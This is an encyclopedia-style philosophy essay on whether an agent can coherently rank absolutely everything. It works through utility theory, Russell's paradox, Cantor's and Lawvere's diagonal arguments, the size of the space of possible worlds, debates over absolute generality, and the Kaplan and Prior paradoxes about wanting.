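# Can an agent coherently hold preferences over absolutely everything?

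## What preferences over everything would have to cover

Decision theory studies how beliefs and desires bear on choice, and what it takes for them to fit together. Its basic notion is preference, in which an agent, usually a person, regards some things as at least as good as others. In textbook examples there are only a few things to compare, such as a bus and a taxi. In more ambitious work, the agent ranks every possible world, every proposition, or every course of action. Around 1900 Georg Cantor and Bertrand Russell, working on the foundations of mathematics, found arguments showing that a few collections of this size do not exist, and that others exist but cannot contain everything one would expect. So whether an agent can have preferences over absolutely everything depends a good deal on what "everything" is a collection of.

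### Preferences, domains and utility

A preference relation ranks items by whether one is at least as good as another, and its domain is the collection of items it ranks. An agent who finds each of two items at least as good as the other is indifferent between them. The relation is complete if it ranks every pair in the domain. It is transitive if, whenever C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as A. A relation with both properties is an ordering, which may contain ties.

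A utility function assigns a number to each item in a domain, with higher numbers for items the agent ranks higher. For a finite domain, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The numbers represent only the order of the items, so an agent who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam could equally well have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 or of 50, 2 and 1.

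John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used lotteries to measure how far apart the cities are on the agent's scale of preference. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Their theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, and it has four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that when B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a real number so that the agent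 ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the numbers weighted by the outcomes' chances. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

The theorem's domain is given in advance, so it doesn't determine which collections an agent could have preferences over. Anyone who wants to extend the theorem from a finite set to "all outcomes" has already assumed that a collection of all outcomes exists.

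### Worlds, propositions, acts and policies

The items in a ranking of everything could be of at least four kinds. A possible world is a way things could be, complete in every detail. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and on the standard account it is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An act, in Leonard Savage's theory, is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. A policy is a rule that assigns a response to every situation or observation an agent may encounter.

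A toy case shows how differently these collections grow. Suppose there are only two open questions, whether it rains and whether a coin lands heads, which makes four worlds. A proposition includes or excludes each world, so there are 16 propositions. If the four worlds are Savage's states and there are three possible outcomes, there are 81 acts. An agent that could face any of four situations, with two possible responses in each, has 16 policies.

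Every item here except worlds is a function, which assigns a value to each member of some collection. Acts and policies are functions by definition. Propositions become functions with a small change of notation. *Predicativity, the Russell-Myhill Paradox, and Church's Intensional Logic* (Walsh 2018) sets out a version due to the philosopher David Kaplan in which a proposition assigns a truth value to each world. This matters because the arguments that descend from Cantor are about collections of functions. Worlds need separate treatment because the definition of a world alone doesn't fix how many there are.

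### Sets, proper classes and Russell's paradox

A set is a collection that counts as a single object, so it can be a member of other collections. Early set theorists assumed that any well-defined condition picks out a set. For example, the condition of being a teacup picks out the set of all teacups, and a self-contradictory condition picks out the empty set. This assumption is usually called naive comprehension, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* traces its history.

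In 1901 Russell found a condition that does not define a set. The set of teacups is not a teacup, so it is not a member of itself. A set of absolutely everything, if there were one, would be a member of itself. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it breaks the condition for belonging to R, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege about the paradox in June 1902, concluding that "under certain circumstances a definable set does not form a whole".

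Because the reasoning uses nothing specific to sets, it also rules out a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. Yanofsky remarks in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that people calmly accept that no such village exists, but for some reason find it more disheartening that some collections do not form sets.

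Modern set theory replaces naive comprehension with a weaker principle, separation, which says that for any set X and any condition, the members of X that satisfy the condition form a set. Russell's reasoning then proves that the set of all members of X that are not members of themselves is not in X, rather than producing a contradiction. Since X can be any set, every set leaves something out, so there is no set of everything. *A Closer Look at the Russell Paradox* (Sheridan, 2021) treats this as a process in which any approximation to Russell's collection from below gives rise to a better one that contains it. Philosophers call a concept of this kind indefinitely extensible, meaning that any definite collection of its instances yields a further instance outside the collection.

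Mathematicians still want to talk about all sets. They call that collection a proper class, meaning one that is too large to be a set. The ordinals, the numbers that continue counting past the finite ones, form another. If the ordinals formed a set, that set would have an ordinal, which would be both one of the ordinals and greater than all of them. Cantor knew this argument and considered it a proof that the collection was "too large" to be a set rather than a paradox. A proper class has members, but on the usual understanding it is not a member of anything, so it cannot be an item in a list or the value of a function.

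### The diagonal argument in general form

Russell arrived at his paradox through Cantor's proof that there is no largest size of set, and the two arguments have the same structure. Lawvere (2006) stated that structure as a theorem of category theory, the general study of mathematical structures and the maps between them, in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint of a 1969 paper. For sets and functions, the theorem needs no specialized tools, and the version here follows Higuchi (2026), *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*.

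Let A and Y be collections, and let E be a table in which the members of A label both the rows and the columns, and each cell holds a member of Y. Write E(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x. Each row is then a function from A to Y. If the rows include every function from A to Y, then every map t from Y to itself has a fixed point, a member y of Y with t(y) = y.

For the proof, go down the diagonal and apply t to each entry. This defines a function h, with h(x) = t(E(x, x)). Since h is a function from A to Y, it must be one of the rows, say row a, so that E(a, x) = h(x) for every x. Now look at column a:

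E(a, a) = h(a) = t(E(a, a)).

So t leaves the entry E(a, a) unchanged, and E(a, a) is the fixed point.

The familiar diagonal argument, as Lawvere pointed out, is the same theorem read backwards. If some map from Y to itself has no fixed point, no table of this kind lists every function from A to Y. Let Y contain just 0 and 1, and let t swap them. The swap has no fixed point, so any table of zeros and ones must miss a function. In a small case one can see which:

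| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| row a | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| row b | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| row c | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| diagonal, swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom line differs from each row in the column with the same letter. Adding it as a fourth row does not help, because that also adds a fourth column, where the new swapped diagonal differs from the new row.

A function from A to {0, 1} amounts to a subset of A, whose members are the items that receive a 1. So no way of assigning subsets of A to members of A reaches every subset, which is Cantor's theorem. Each member of A has its own subset, the one containing only that member, so A has more subsets than members, whether A is finite or infinite. Russell's paradox comes from the same kind of table, with all sets labelling both the rows and the columns, and a 1 wherever the column's set is a member of the row's set. The swapped diagonal marks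 the sets that are not members of themselves, and no row matches it.

The choice of 0 and 1 makes no difference. If Y has two or more members, a map that sends one chosen member to some other member, and everything else to the chosen one, has no fixed point. Higuchi concludes that a full table exists only when Y has exactly one member (and A has at least one). If Y is a scale of value, each row of the table is a way of valuing every item in A. A table containing every valuation is then possible only if the scale has a single value, so that all items are worth the same.

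### One ordering and every ordering

That result does not prove that nobody can rank everything, though it is easy to think it does. People who doubt that an agent can have preferences over everything often confuse three different questions.

One question is whether there is a domain of everything. If the items being ranked are sets and a domain has to be a set, no such domain exists. If the items are possible worlds, the answer depends on what worlds are and how finely they differ.

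If there is a domain of everything, there is no general obstacle to one preference ordering covering it. A trivial example is indifference between all items, which is complete and transitive on any domain. Even a proper class can have an ordering, in the sense of a rule for comparing any two of its members. For example, "the larger the better" ranks all the ordinals, although they do not form a set. Whether real numbers can represent such an ordering is a separate question.

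Finally, the domain cannot contain, as possibilities, agents holding every ordering of it, and counting is enough to show this. The idea that it could has some appeal because it seems an agent might have had any preferences at all. If worlds are complete ways things could be, there ought to be a world for each set of preferences the agent might have had.

If a domain has two worlds, and each world settles which ordering of them a particular agent holds, there are three orderings the agent could hold: the first world is better, the second is better, or they tie. Two worlds are too few for each ordering to be held in a different world. Three worlds have thirteen orderings: one in which all three tie, six in which two tie and the third is above or below them, and six with no ties. *Lucky Cars in Fubini Rankings and Unit Fubini Rankings* (Barreto, Beerbower and colleagues, 2025) lists the same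 thirteen as the possible results of a race between three competitors. It credits the general formula to Arthur Cayley. For each number of tiers k, the number of ways to divide the items into k groups is multiplied by the k! ways to arrange the groups, and the results are added up. Four items have 75 orderings and five have 541. Only a domain with a single world has enough worlds for all its orderings, since it has just one ordering.

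An infinite domain also has more preference orderings than worlds. Each subset of the worlds determines an ordering with two tiers, its members on top and all other worlds below. Different subsets give different orderings, except that the empty subset and the whole domain both give total indifference. There are therefore at least as many orderings as subsets, since removing one member doesn't change the size of an infinite collection. By Cantor's theorem, there are more subsets than worlds.

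The count assumes one agent per world. Two worlds with two agents each contain four agents in total, enough for three orderings. If there are infinitely many worlds, extra agents don't help unless some world contains more agents than there are worlds. Otherwise, there are no more agents in total than worlds.

The counting argument rules out a principle of plenitude, on which every ordering is held by somebody in some world. It doesn't rule out any single ordering. Each of the thirteen is a coherent ranking of the three worlds, and an agent who holds it can live in one of them, even though that agent is then ranking their own world. Yanofsky shows that the argument doesn't need the diagonal, only some way of changing every row in at least one place, and asks, without answering, whether self-reference plays any real part in it. Weaker principles of plenitude may survive, because the theorem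 concerns tables that list all functions, and a weaker principle can require fewer. In *Universal interactive preferences*, Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee (2016) prove that if suitable families of continuous functions can encode the preferences agents may hold about the world and about one another, then there is a universal space of preference types, which is roughly a catalogue of those preferences.

Preferences over everything are coherent if their description is free of contradiction and they satisfy the axioms of rational preference. Either condition can hold without the other. An agent might find B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefer A to C. Starting with A, the agent will trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up where it began with less money. This is a standard argument that such preferences are irrational, but someone could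 have them without contradiction. A complete and transitive ordering of the set of all sets would break no axiom of preference, but its description is contradictory, so no such ordering exists.

Completeness is the hardest axiom for a ranking of everything to satisfy. A rational agent probably doesn't have to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers hold that rationality constrains only the comparisons an agent does make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that any gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without violating the other axioms, transitivity in particular. An agent whose gaps can be filled this way still counts as coherent, though it does not yet have preferences over everything.

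## Whether all possible worlds form one domain

The definition of a possible world leaves open how many there are, but a counting argument suggests that there are too many to form a set. A cardinal number is the size of a set, finite or infinite. Suppose that for every cardinal number there could be exactly that many electrons. Then there are at least as many worlds as cardinals, since worlds with different numbers of electrons are different worlds. But no set contains all the cardinals, because Cantor's theorem implies that for any set of cardinals there is a cardinal larger than all of them. If the worlds formed a set, then by a standard axiom of set theory, replacing each world with its number of electrons would also produce a set. That set would contain every cardinal, which is impossible.

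All of this is standard set theory except the supposition about electrons. Sider (2009), in *Williamson's Many Necessary Existents*, defends a similar premise about things that are not sets, arguing that any limit would be arbitrary. It would be strange if there could be 30,000 electrons but no more, and just as strange if there could be as many electrons as whole numbers but not some larger infinity of them.

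One might reply that spacetime limits how many electrons a world can contain. A continuous four-dimensional spacetime has as many points as there are real numbers, so if no two electrons can share a point, it can hold at most that many. Bricker (2018), in *All Worlds in One*, avoids this reply with an argument that doesn't involve electrons. People have taken seriously the ideas that time is discrete and that it is finite, so for every whole number n there could be a world with exactly n instants. The ordinals are a natural continuation of the whole numbers. Bricker concludes that for every ordinal there is a world whose instants are ordered like that ordinal, and so the worlds form a proper class. The appeal to natural continuation is the weakest step. Someone can accept a world with ten instants and reject the larger ordinals without contradiction, though they then need to explain where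 possibility stops.

The problem arises for people who mean "all possible worlds" literally, and an agent with narrower concerns avoids it. Suppose a world is an assignment of one real number, say the strength of a field, to each point of a continuous four-dimensional spacetime. Then the worlds form a set. There are 2^c of them, where c is the number of real numbers, or only c if the field has to vary continuously.

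### Recombination and the size of spacetime

The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds are concrete universes, unconnected in space or time to ours or to one another. He also held a principle of recombination. If one world contains a unicorn and another contains a dragon, then some third world contains duplicates of both, side by side. In 1984 Peter Forrest and David Armstrong argued that this principle, if unrestricted, implies that there is no set of all worlds. Lewis instead took their argument to refute the unrestricted principle. Bricker reconstructs Lewis's version in fourteen steps, which condense to these five.

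1. By recombination, some world contains separate duplicates of all the worlds. Call it Giganto.
2. Giganto's atoms, the parts that have no smaller parts, form a set. Let k be the number of them.
3. For each non-empty subset of these atoms, there is a world like Giganto in which only those atoms remain. So there are 2^k − 1 variants of Giganto.
4. Giganto contains a separate duplicate of each variant, with at least one atom in each. So Giganto has at least 2^k − 1 atoms.
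5. But 2^k − 1 is greater than k whenever k is greater than 1, which is a contradiction.

If Giganto had three atoms, its seven variants would contain twelve atoms in total, and all twelve would have to fit into a world with only three atoms.

In 1986 Lewis believed that the worlds form a set, and he accepted recombination only with the proviso "size and shape permitting". Under this proviso, duplicates can coexist if some possible spacetime has room for them all. Perhaps no spacetime has room for duplicates of every world, so the principle no longer implies that Giganto exists. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports Daniel Nolan's complaint that the proviso is unnecessary and puts a mysterious limit on spatiotemporal relations.

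In *Recombination unbound* (1996), Nolan himself proposes keeping recombination unrestricted and accepting that the worlds form a proper class. He could do so because he had found a gap in step 3 of the argument. Deleting different atoms need not produce different worlds. If all atoms are exact duplicates and only their number matters, Giganto has at most k variants. When k is infinite, this causes no problem, because k worlds with at most k atoms each have no more than k atoms in total. Step 3 doesn't have this gap for anyone who thinks two worlds can differ merely in which individuals they contain, but Lewis did not think so.

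Bricker closes it in another way, by adding assumptions about variety. If there is a world with Giganto's structure in which no two parts are duplicates, deleting different atoms always leaves different worlds. Worlds with ordinal time also close it, because there are more than k ways to order k instants. Saying that Giganto has too many atoms to form a set doesn't help, since the contradiction returns for any definite size beyond the cardinals. Bricker therefore gives up unrestricted recombination and holds that every world has set-many atoms, that for each cardinal some world has exactly that many atoms, and that the worlds together form a proper class. This view depends on a principle that ties the size of reality to the size of the cardinals, and Bricker admits to not knowing how to defend the principle's truth.

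Nolan and Bricker disagree about recombination but agree about the number of worlds. Bricker says that Lewis later abandoned the view that all possible individuals form a set. The case for a proper class looks stronger than the case for a set, but it rests on a dislike of arbitrary limits that not everyone will share.

Accepting it has a cost for someone who thinks, like Lewis, that worlds are concrete. On the iterative conception, sets form in stages, and the first stage produces a set of everything that is not a set. If concrete worlds are not sets, they should all belong to that first set, and Sider concludes that a realist who accepts a proper class of worlds has to reject this conception of sets. Philosophers who define worlds as sets of propositions run into a different problem. Bueno, Menzel and Zalta (2014), in *Worlds and Propositions Set Free*, trace a Russell-style paradox about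 worlds to the use of set theory in the definition. (Kaplan's paradox, about attitudes to propositions, is a further difficulty.)

### Indefinite extensibility

If the worlds form a proper class, they can still be a domain unless a domain has to be one object. Richard Cartwright identified, but did not accept, the principle that it does, known as the All-in-One principle. On this principle, the things we talk about on any occasion must make up a set or something like a set, so nobody can talk about all worlds at once, let alone rank them.

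One argument for the principle starts from indefinite extensibility, a pattern that Russell noticed in 1906 and Michael Dummett later built a philosophy of mathematics around. *Absolute Generality* (Rayo and Uzquiano 2006), a collection of essays on the subject, presents the argument as a challenge to say which things are sets. Given any collection you offer, Russell's reasoning produces a set outside it, and adding that set gives a larger collection to which the same reasoning applies. Most logicians conclude that no set contains all the sets that are not members of themselves. Dummett's followers conclude instead that the set exists and that we had not been talking about all sets.

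As Stewart Shapiro and Crispin Wright interpret him in the same volume, Russell also suggested that a concept is indefinitely extensible only if each ordinal can be matched with a different instance of it. "Possible world" meets this condition, given Bricker's worlds with ordinal time. For any set of worlds, there is also a cardinal larger than the number of electrons in any of them, so a world with that many electrons is not in the set and can be added to it.

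The extension argument proves that no *set* of worlds is complete. Extending this conclusion to every *definite collection* of worlds requires assuming that every definite collection is a set, which is more or less the All-in-One principle again. Someone can accept every step of the argument and still hold that the worlds are definite, but too many to be members of one thing.

### Absolutism

Absolutists hold that we can talk about absolutely everything, and that philosophers often do. For example, a philosopher who says that there are no abstract objects can't dismiss a counterexample by replying that it was not under discussion. The best-known defence of absolutism is Timothy Williamson's paper "Everything" (2003).

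The simplest way to resist the All-in-One principle uses plural expressions. In "the worlds are too many to form a set", "the worlds" refers to many worlds, not to a single thing that contains them. On this approach, which goes back to George Boolos in the 1980s, saying that there is a domain of worlds amounts to saying that there are the worlds. Williamson's own defence uses higher-order quantification, which generalizes over what predicates contribute to a sentence. From "Ann is patient and Bob isn't" it follows that Ann is something that Bob isn't. Here "something" does not obviously stand for an object, so what it stands for need not be included among the objects. An absolutist can describe a preference relation in the same way, as what the predicate "is at least as good as" contributes to a sentence.

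An absolutist who uses these resources needs quantifiers of a higher level to give a general theory of what sentences mean at one level, and then higher ones again. Rayo and Uzquiano doubt that English has plural expressions for the levels above the second. *Everything, and then some* discusses Williamson's hierarchy and distinguishes the letter of absolutism from its spirit. The worry is about the spirit, because even if quantifiers over objects leave out no object, each new level generalizes in a way that the levels below could not.

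A second problem concerns how many things there are. Some theories say that any things whatever have a sum, an object made up of exactly those things. Gabriel Uzquiano pointed out that one such theory implies that the number of things in the universe has a size immediately below it, while a standard theory of sets that can have non-sets as members implies that it doesn't. If both theories are about absolutely everything, they can't both be true. Uzquiano thinks that in some such cases we should stop claiming that one of the theories covers everything.

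Williamson doesn't believe in Lewis's universes, but he also faces a version of the counting argument. He holds that whatever could exist does exist, although much of it has no location. Sider shows that, on this view, if there is no limit to how many non-sets there could be, there is no limit to how many there are, and they don't form a set. This is awkward for set theory, but an absolutist who uses plurals can still talk about all of them.

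### Relativism and the problem of stating it

Relativists hold that any domain can be exceeded. Studd (2017) describes much of the dispute as a trade-off between generality and collectability. Absolutists can talk about everything, but must accept that some things do not form a set. Relativists can say that any things we talk about form a set, provided we move to a wider domain that contains it.

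Collectability is quite appealing. The planets form a set, and so do the natural numbers. If the sets that are not members of themselves are just further things, it is hard to say what prevents them from forming a set too. In his chapter of Rayo and Uzquiano's volume, Kit Fine argues that we accept a set of all natural numbers because we understand talk of all of them and can then introduce a set with exactly those members. Refusing to do the same for the sets seems to him a prejudice against large infinities.

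Fine's argument does not assume the All-in-One principle. It starts from the absolutist's own use of "everything" and introduces a wider use, on which there is a set of all the things in the first range that are not members of themselves. By Russell's reasoning, this set was not in the first range. An absolutist will deny that the wider use exists, on the grounds that declaring that there is such a set does not make it so. Much of the dispute is about whether a set's existence requires so little that declaring it can be enough.

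Michael Glanzberg argues that the range changes because reflecting on the paradox moves us into a new context with a larger background domain, much as the range of "everyone is on board" changes from one aircraft to the next. Relativists disagree about whether the range was restricted to begin with. Studd (2011), in *Absolute and Relative Generality*, distinguishes restrictionists, who think every quantifier has a limited range, from expansionists, who think its range can always grow. Fine prefers expansionism because we seem to have the plain concept of a set, and a restrictionist needs to explain why "all sets" can't mean everything that falls under that concept.

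The standard objection is that relativists can't say what they believe. If the words in "no quantifier ranges over absolutely everything" have a restricted range, an absolutist can agree with the sentence, because an unrestricted quantifier might lie outside that range. If the words are unrestricted, the sentence is false, because it quantifies over absolutely everything itself.

Some relativists answer with a schema, a sentence pattern with a blank, and commit themselves to every sentence made by filling the blank. For any domain you specify, they will say that something lies outside it. But relativists also need to deny that any given domain is complete, and a schema has no straightforward negation. Fine adds that it is hard to see how someone could accept every instance but be unable to accept that every instance is true.

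He therefore states relativism as a claim about possibility. Necessarily, whatever interpretation of "everything" someone adopts, a wider one is possible. The possibility concerns what our words might range over, while the facts about particles and swans stay fixed. An interpretation must also be rigid, meaning that it covers the same things whatever further interpretations we introduce.

In the more recent *Absolute Generality as a Higher-Order Identity*, Russo argues that the modal version fails because we can combine all universal quantifiers into one, Π. Something holds of everything in the sense of Π if it holds of everything in every sense. Necessarily, no quantifier is more general than Π. This objection seems weaker against Fine than Russo suggests. Π covers more things as new interpretations become available, so it is not rigid, and Fine required rigidity to exclude ranges that grow.

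Russo proposes a way to generalize without quantifiers. If being a whale is the same property as being a whale and a mammal, then being a whale entails being a mammal. This is a general claim about whales that doesn't quantify over them. Relativism can then be stated as the thesis that being a quantifier entails not being absolutely general, which Russo proves is consistent. The approach requires a fairly coarse theory of properties, on which logically equivalent descriptions pick out the same property, and some philosophers will reject that theory. For those who accept it, the charge that relativism refutes itself is no longer decisive.

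Relativism about sets need not lead to relativism about worlds. A new use of "set" might introduce new cardinals, and by the premise of the counting argument there would then be worlds with that many electrons. This expansion makes sense if worlds are abstract descriptions, but it is much harder to accept if they are Lewis's concrete universes, since changing the meaning of "everything" doesn't create electrons. Fine doesn't want atoms to count as extensible merely because there could have been more of them.

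### Potentialism

Potentialists think the totality is never complete. In Øystein Linnebo's version, which concerns sets, any things that exist at a given stage can form a set, and no stage contains all the sets there could be. We can still make general claims about sets by reading "every set is F" as "necessarily, every set is F" and "some set is F" as "possibly, some set is F", where "necessarily" means "however we continue from the present stage". Linnebo proved that, given modest assumptions about how the stages fit together, ordinary logical reasoning carries over to the translated sentences. A potentialist can therefore use most of standard mathematics, and can generalize in a way that relativists without a modal vocabulary cannot.

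Potentialism is awkward to apply to worlds. A world is already a possibility, so "there could be more possible worlds" seems to mean that something is possibly possible without being possible, which the usual logic of possibility rules out. The potentialist therefore needs a different notion of possibility, and can't explain it in terms of worlds because it is supposed to generate them. Bricker refuses to take any kind of possibility as basic, and so rejects the idea that reality is indefinitely extensible. Someone who accepts a basic kind of possibility doesn't have this reason to reject the idea. Potentialism probably suits theories on which people construct worlds out of sentences or sets better than it suits Lewis's theory.

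### A utility function on all worlds

Suppose first that the absolutists are right, and the worlds are a proper class that an agent can rank. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as stated earlier, covers a finite set of outcomes. A short derivation from it extends their method of measuring utility to a class of any size, provided each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes.

A finite lottery is a finite list of worlds with chances that add up to 1. Such a list is a set however many worlds there are, as long as each world can be a member of a set. Suppose the agent's preferences over all finite lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and that independence preserves strict preference too. If the agent is indifferent between all worlds, every world gets utility 0. Otherwise, the agent prefers some world a to another world b, and we can set u(a)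 = 1 and u(b) = 0. We can then calibrate any other world w against these two.

- If w is no better than a and no worse than b, then for some p the agent is indifferent between w and a lottery that gives a with chance p and b otherwise. Let u(w) = p.
- If w is better than a, then for some p the agent is indifferent between a and a lottery that gives w with chance p and b otherwise. Let u(w) = 1/p.
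- If w is worse than b, then for some p the agent is indifferent between b and a lottery that gives a with chance p and w otherwise. Let u(w) = −p/(1 − p).

Continuity ensures that there is such a p, and independence ensures that there is only one, because a greater chance of the better world always improves a lottery. For example, if the agent is indifferent between a for certain and a lottery with a one-quarter chance of w and a three-quarters chance of b, then w has utility 4. If the agent is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery with a four-fifths chance of a and a one-fifth chance of w, then w has utility −4.

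These numbers represent the agent's preferences. Any two finite lotteries together involve only finitely many worlds, so the ordinary theorem applies to those worlds along with a and b. Fixing the utilities of a and b leaves only one possible value for each other world w, so the theorem gives w the same number, u(w), whichever finite set it appears in. The agent therefore ranks the two lotteries by expected utility. The proof doesn't require a set of all worlds. It also requires no choices after a and b, so we can define u from the preference relation and those two worlds.

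The real numbers, unlike the worlds, form a set. If the worlds with any given utility formed a set, all the worlds together would too. So a proper class of worlds must share some utility, and the agent is indifferent between them. An agent that always prefers more happy people, through every infinite cardinal, can't satisfy all four axioms. It would have to give up continuity or use a scale of value larger than the real numbers.

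The utility function is itself a proper class, so it can't be a member of any collection. An agent unsure which of two utility functions to adopt therefore can't have a lottery with those functions as its outcomes. It can instead label the functions 1 and 2, use the labels as outcomes, and write one combined rule that gives a value for each label and world. This works for any family of functions for which there are enough labels. But by the diagonal argument, using worlds as labels always leaves some functions unlabelled, so the agent still has no collection of all the utility functions it might have had.

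A lottery also can't give every world in a proper class a chance above zero. For any whole number n, at most n worlds can have a chance of 1/n or more, so at most countably many can have a chance above zero. Assigning probabilities to collections of worlds, as mathematicians do for the real numbers, doesn't remove the limit, because a function can't assign a value to a collection that is a proper class.

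Relativists can use the same calibration within each domain. If the domain grows and the agent's preferences among the old lotteries don't change, every old world keeps its utility, since its utility depended only on the world itself and on a and b. Relativists have more trouble saying that the agent ranks *every* world. Using Russo's device, they would say that being a pair of worlds entails being a pair that the agent ranks. That could be true of a ranking given by a fixed rule, but it seems too strong for a person's actual preferences, which are hardly part of what it is to be a world.

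Florio and Jones (2023), in *Two conceptions of absolute generality*, distinguish a domain that contains every potential counterexample to a generalization from a domain that no other domain extends. The two coincide in standard settings but can differ in more complex ones. The first seems to be the one that matters for preferences. If no world could be a counterexample to the claim that the agent ranks every world, the existence of a larger domain doesn't undermine that claim.

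Potentialists can say that, necessarily, the agent's rule ranks any two worlds, without supposing that a finished utility function exists. A rule that calibrates each new world against a and b would meet this condition, but only on the assumption that adding new worlds does not change earlier comparisons. Whether an agent's preferences should be that stable as its domain grows is a separate question.

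## Wanting any proposition whatever

Even if all possible worlds form one domain, few people want anything detailed enough to single out one world. They want it to stay dry tomorrow, or their team to win, and these are propositions. It seems that, for any proposition, an agent could have wanted it and nothing else. In the 1970s David Kaplan found that this can't be right if propositions are sets of worlds. His examples concern thinking and asking, but the argument works equally well for wanting.

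Here, wanting something means having it as a goal. An agent whose only goal is rain prefers every world where it rains to every world where it doesn't, and is otherwise indifferent. So an agent with a single want has one of the two-tier orderings counted earlier, unless what it wants is true in every world or in none. Then it is indifferent between all worlds.

### Kaplan's paradox

In *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, Lindström uses "principle of plenitude" for Kaplan's assumption that any proposition could be the only one an agent has in mind. The version of the argument below replaces thinking with wanting.

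1. For every set of worlds, there is a proposition true in exactly those worlds. So there are at least as many propositions as sets of worlds, and by Cantor's theorem more propositions than worlds.
2. By plenitude, for each proposition p there is a world where the agent wants p and nothing else. Pick one such world for each p.
3. Different propositions get different worlds, since nobody can want only p and also want only q.
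4. So there are at least as many worlds as propositions, which contradicts step 1.

In the toy case with rain and a coin, there are four worlds and 16 propositions, so at least twelve propositions are never the agent's only want. The diagonal argument picks out one of the twelve. Suppose the agent's wants are these:

| World | The agent's only want | Does it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| rain, heads | rain | yes |
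| rain, tails | heads | no |
| dry, heads | dry weather | yes |
| dry, tails | rain and heads | no |

The agent fails to get what it wants in exactly the two worlds where the coin lands tails, and there is no world where it wants only tails. The same pattern holds if we change the last row so that the agent wants tails there. The agent then gets what it wants in that world and fails only in the world with rain and tails, but now there is no world where it wants only "rain and tails".

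Lindström points out that the argument doesn't assume that propositions true in the same worlds are identical. If they can differ, there are even more propositions to find worlds for. The argument also works if there are too many worlds to form a set, because a plural version of Cantor's theorem still applies. On that version, there are more ways to select some of the worlds than there are worlds, as long as there are at least two worlds.

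Kaplan held that logic alone should not decide whether plenitude is true. He did not insist that it is, and there might be deep reasons why some propositions can't be the content of anyone's thought. But if logic refutes plenitude, it also settles how far facts about attitudes can vary independently of other facts, which looks like a question for metaphysics. One can reply that we define logical truth in the framework of possible worlds, so it is no surprise if that framework has logical consequences of its own. This dispute matters less than it might seem, because plenitude also fails in a much simpler setting without possible worlds.

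### Prior's theorem

The logician Arthur Prior published the relevant result in 1961. Write W for "the agent wants that", and let Λ be the proposition that nothing the agent wants is true, which in symbols is ∀p(Wp → ¬p). Prior's theorem is

WΛ → ∃p(Wp ∧ p) ∧ ∃p(Wp ∧ ¬p).

If an agent wants every proposition it wants to be false, then it must want at least one true proposition and at least one false one.

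1. Suppose the agent wants Λ.
2. Suppose for the moment that Λ is true. Then everything the agent wants is false. Λ is one of the things it wants, so Λ is false, which is a contradiction.
3. So Λ is false. The agent therefore wants something false, namely Λ.
4. Since Λ is false, not everything the agent wants is false. So it also wants something true.

The true proposition the agent wants can't be Λ, so the agent has at least two wants. Suppose an agent wants only Λ and that it rain. One of its wants has to be true, and Λ is false, so it rains. This is odd, because we shouldn't be able to work out the weather from a list of someone's wants.

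Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016), in *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox*, note that the proof uses only the logic of "not", "and" and "if", together with universal instantiation, the rule that whatever holds of every proposition holds of any particular one. It therefore involves no set theory or counting. The theorem also refutes plenitude directly, because plenitude implies that Λ could be the agent's only want. Uzquiano (2018), in *Cantorian Counterexamples and the Limits of Thought*, similarly observes that the negation of Kaplan's principle is a theorem of a simple deductive system in which cardinality seems to play no role.

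It is implausible that anyone who wants something also wants everything that follows from it. If that were so, every agent with a want would also want some trivial truth, such as that it will either rain or not, and the theorem would be less surprising. W can also stand for things that clearly don't work this way, such as writing. Williamson, in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano*, describes visibly writing, at 8.45 one morning, that whatever he visibly wrote at 8.45 was not so, and writing nothing else. By Prior's theorem, he wrote at least two things, one of them true. Williamson objects that the theorem appears to yield false predictions about events that anyone in the room could observe. The difficulty remains however finely we distinguish propositions. Even if there were only two, the true one and the false one, Williamson would have had to write both.

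### Lewis's limit on what we can think

David Lewis answered Kaplan by rejecting plenitude. On Lewis's view, a state of mind counts as a desire for rain roughly because of the role it plays in a person's behaviour. Most sets of worlds are too jumbled to be the content of any state of mind, so an agent couldn't want the corresponding propositions at all, let alone want one of them and nothing else.

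This is a reasonable answer to the counting argument, since a person can have only some of the attitudes that sets of worlds would supply. It is a weaker answer to Prior, because Λ has a one-line definition and it is easy to imagine a monk whose last want is that none of his wants come true. Lindström derives the contradiction from Λ alone, without assuming that every set of worlds gives a proposition.

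Lewis could reply that a short sentence can express a very untidy set of worlds. To find out where Λ is true, we would have to know what the agent wants in every world and whether the agent gets it, and the resulting set may have no simple description in other terms. This is fair, but it makes the reply harder to accept, because the reply now has to apply to a sentence that people understand and could sincerely use to report what they want.

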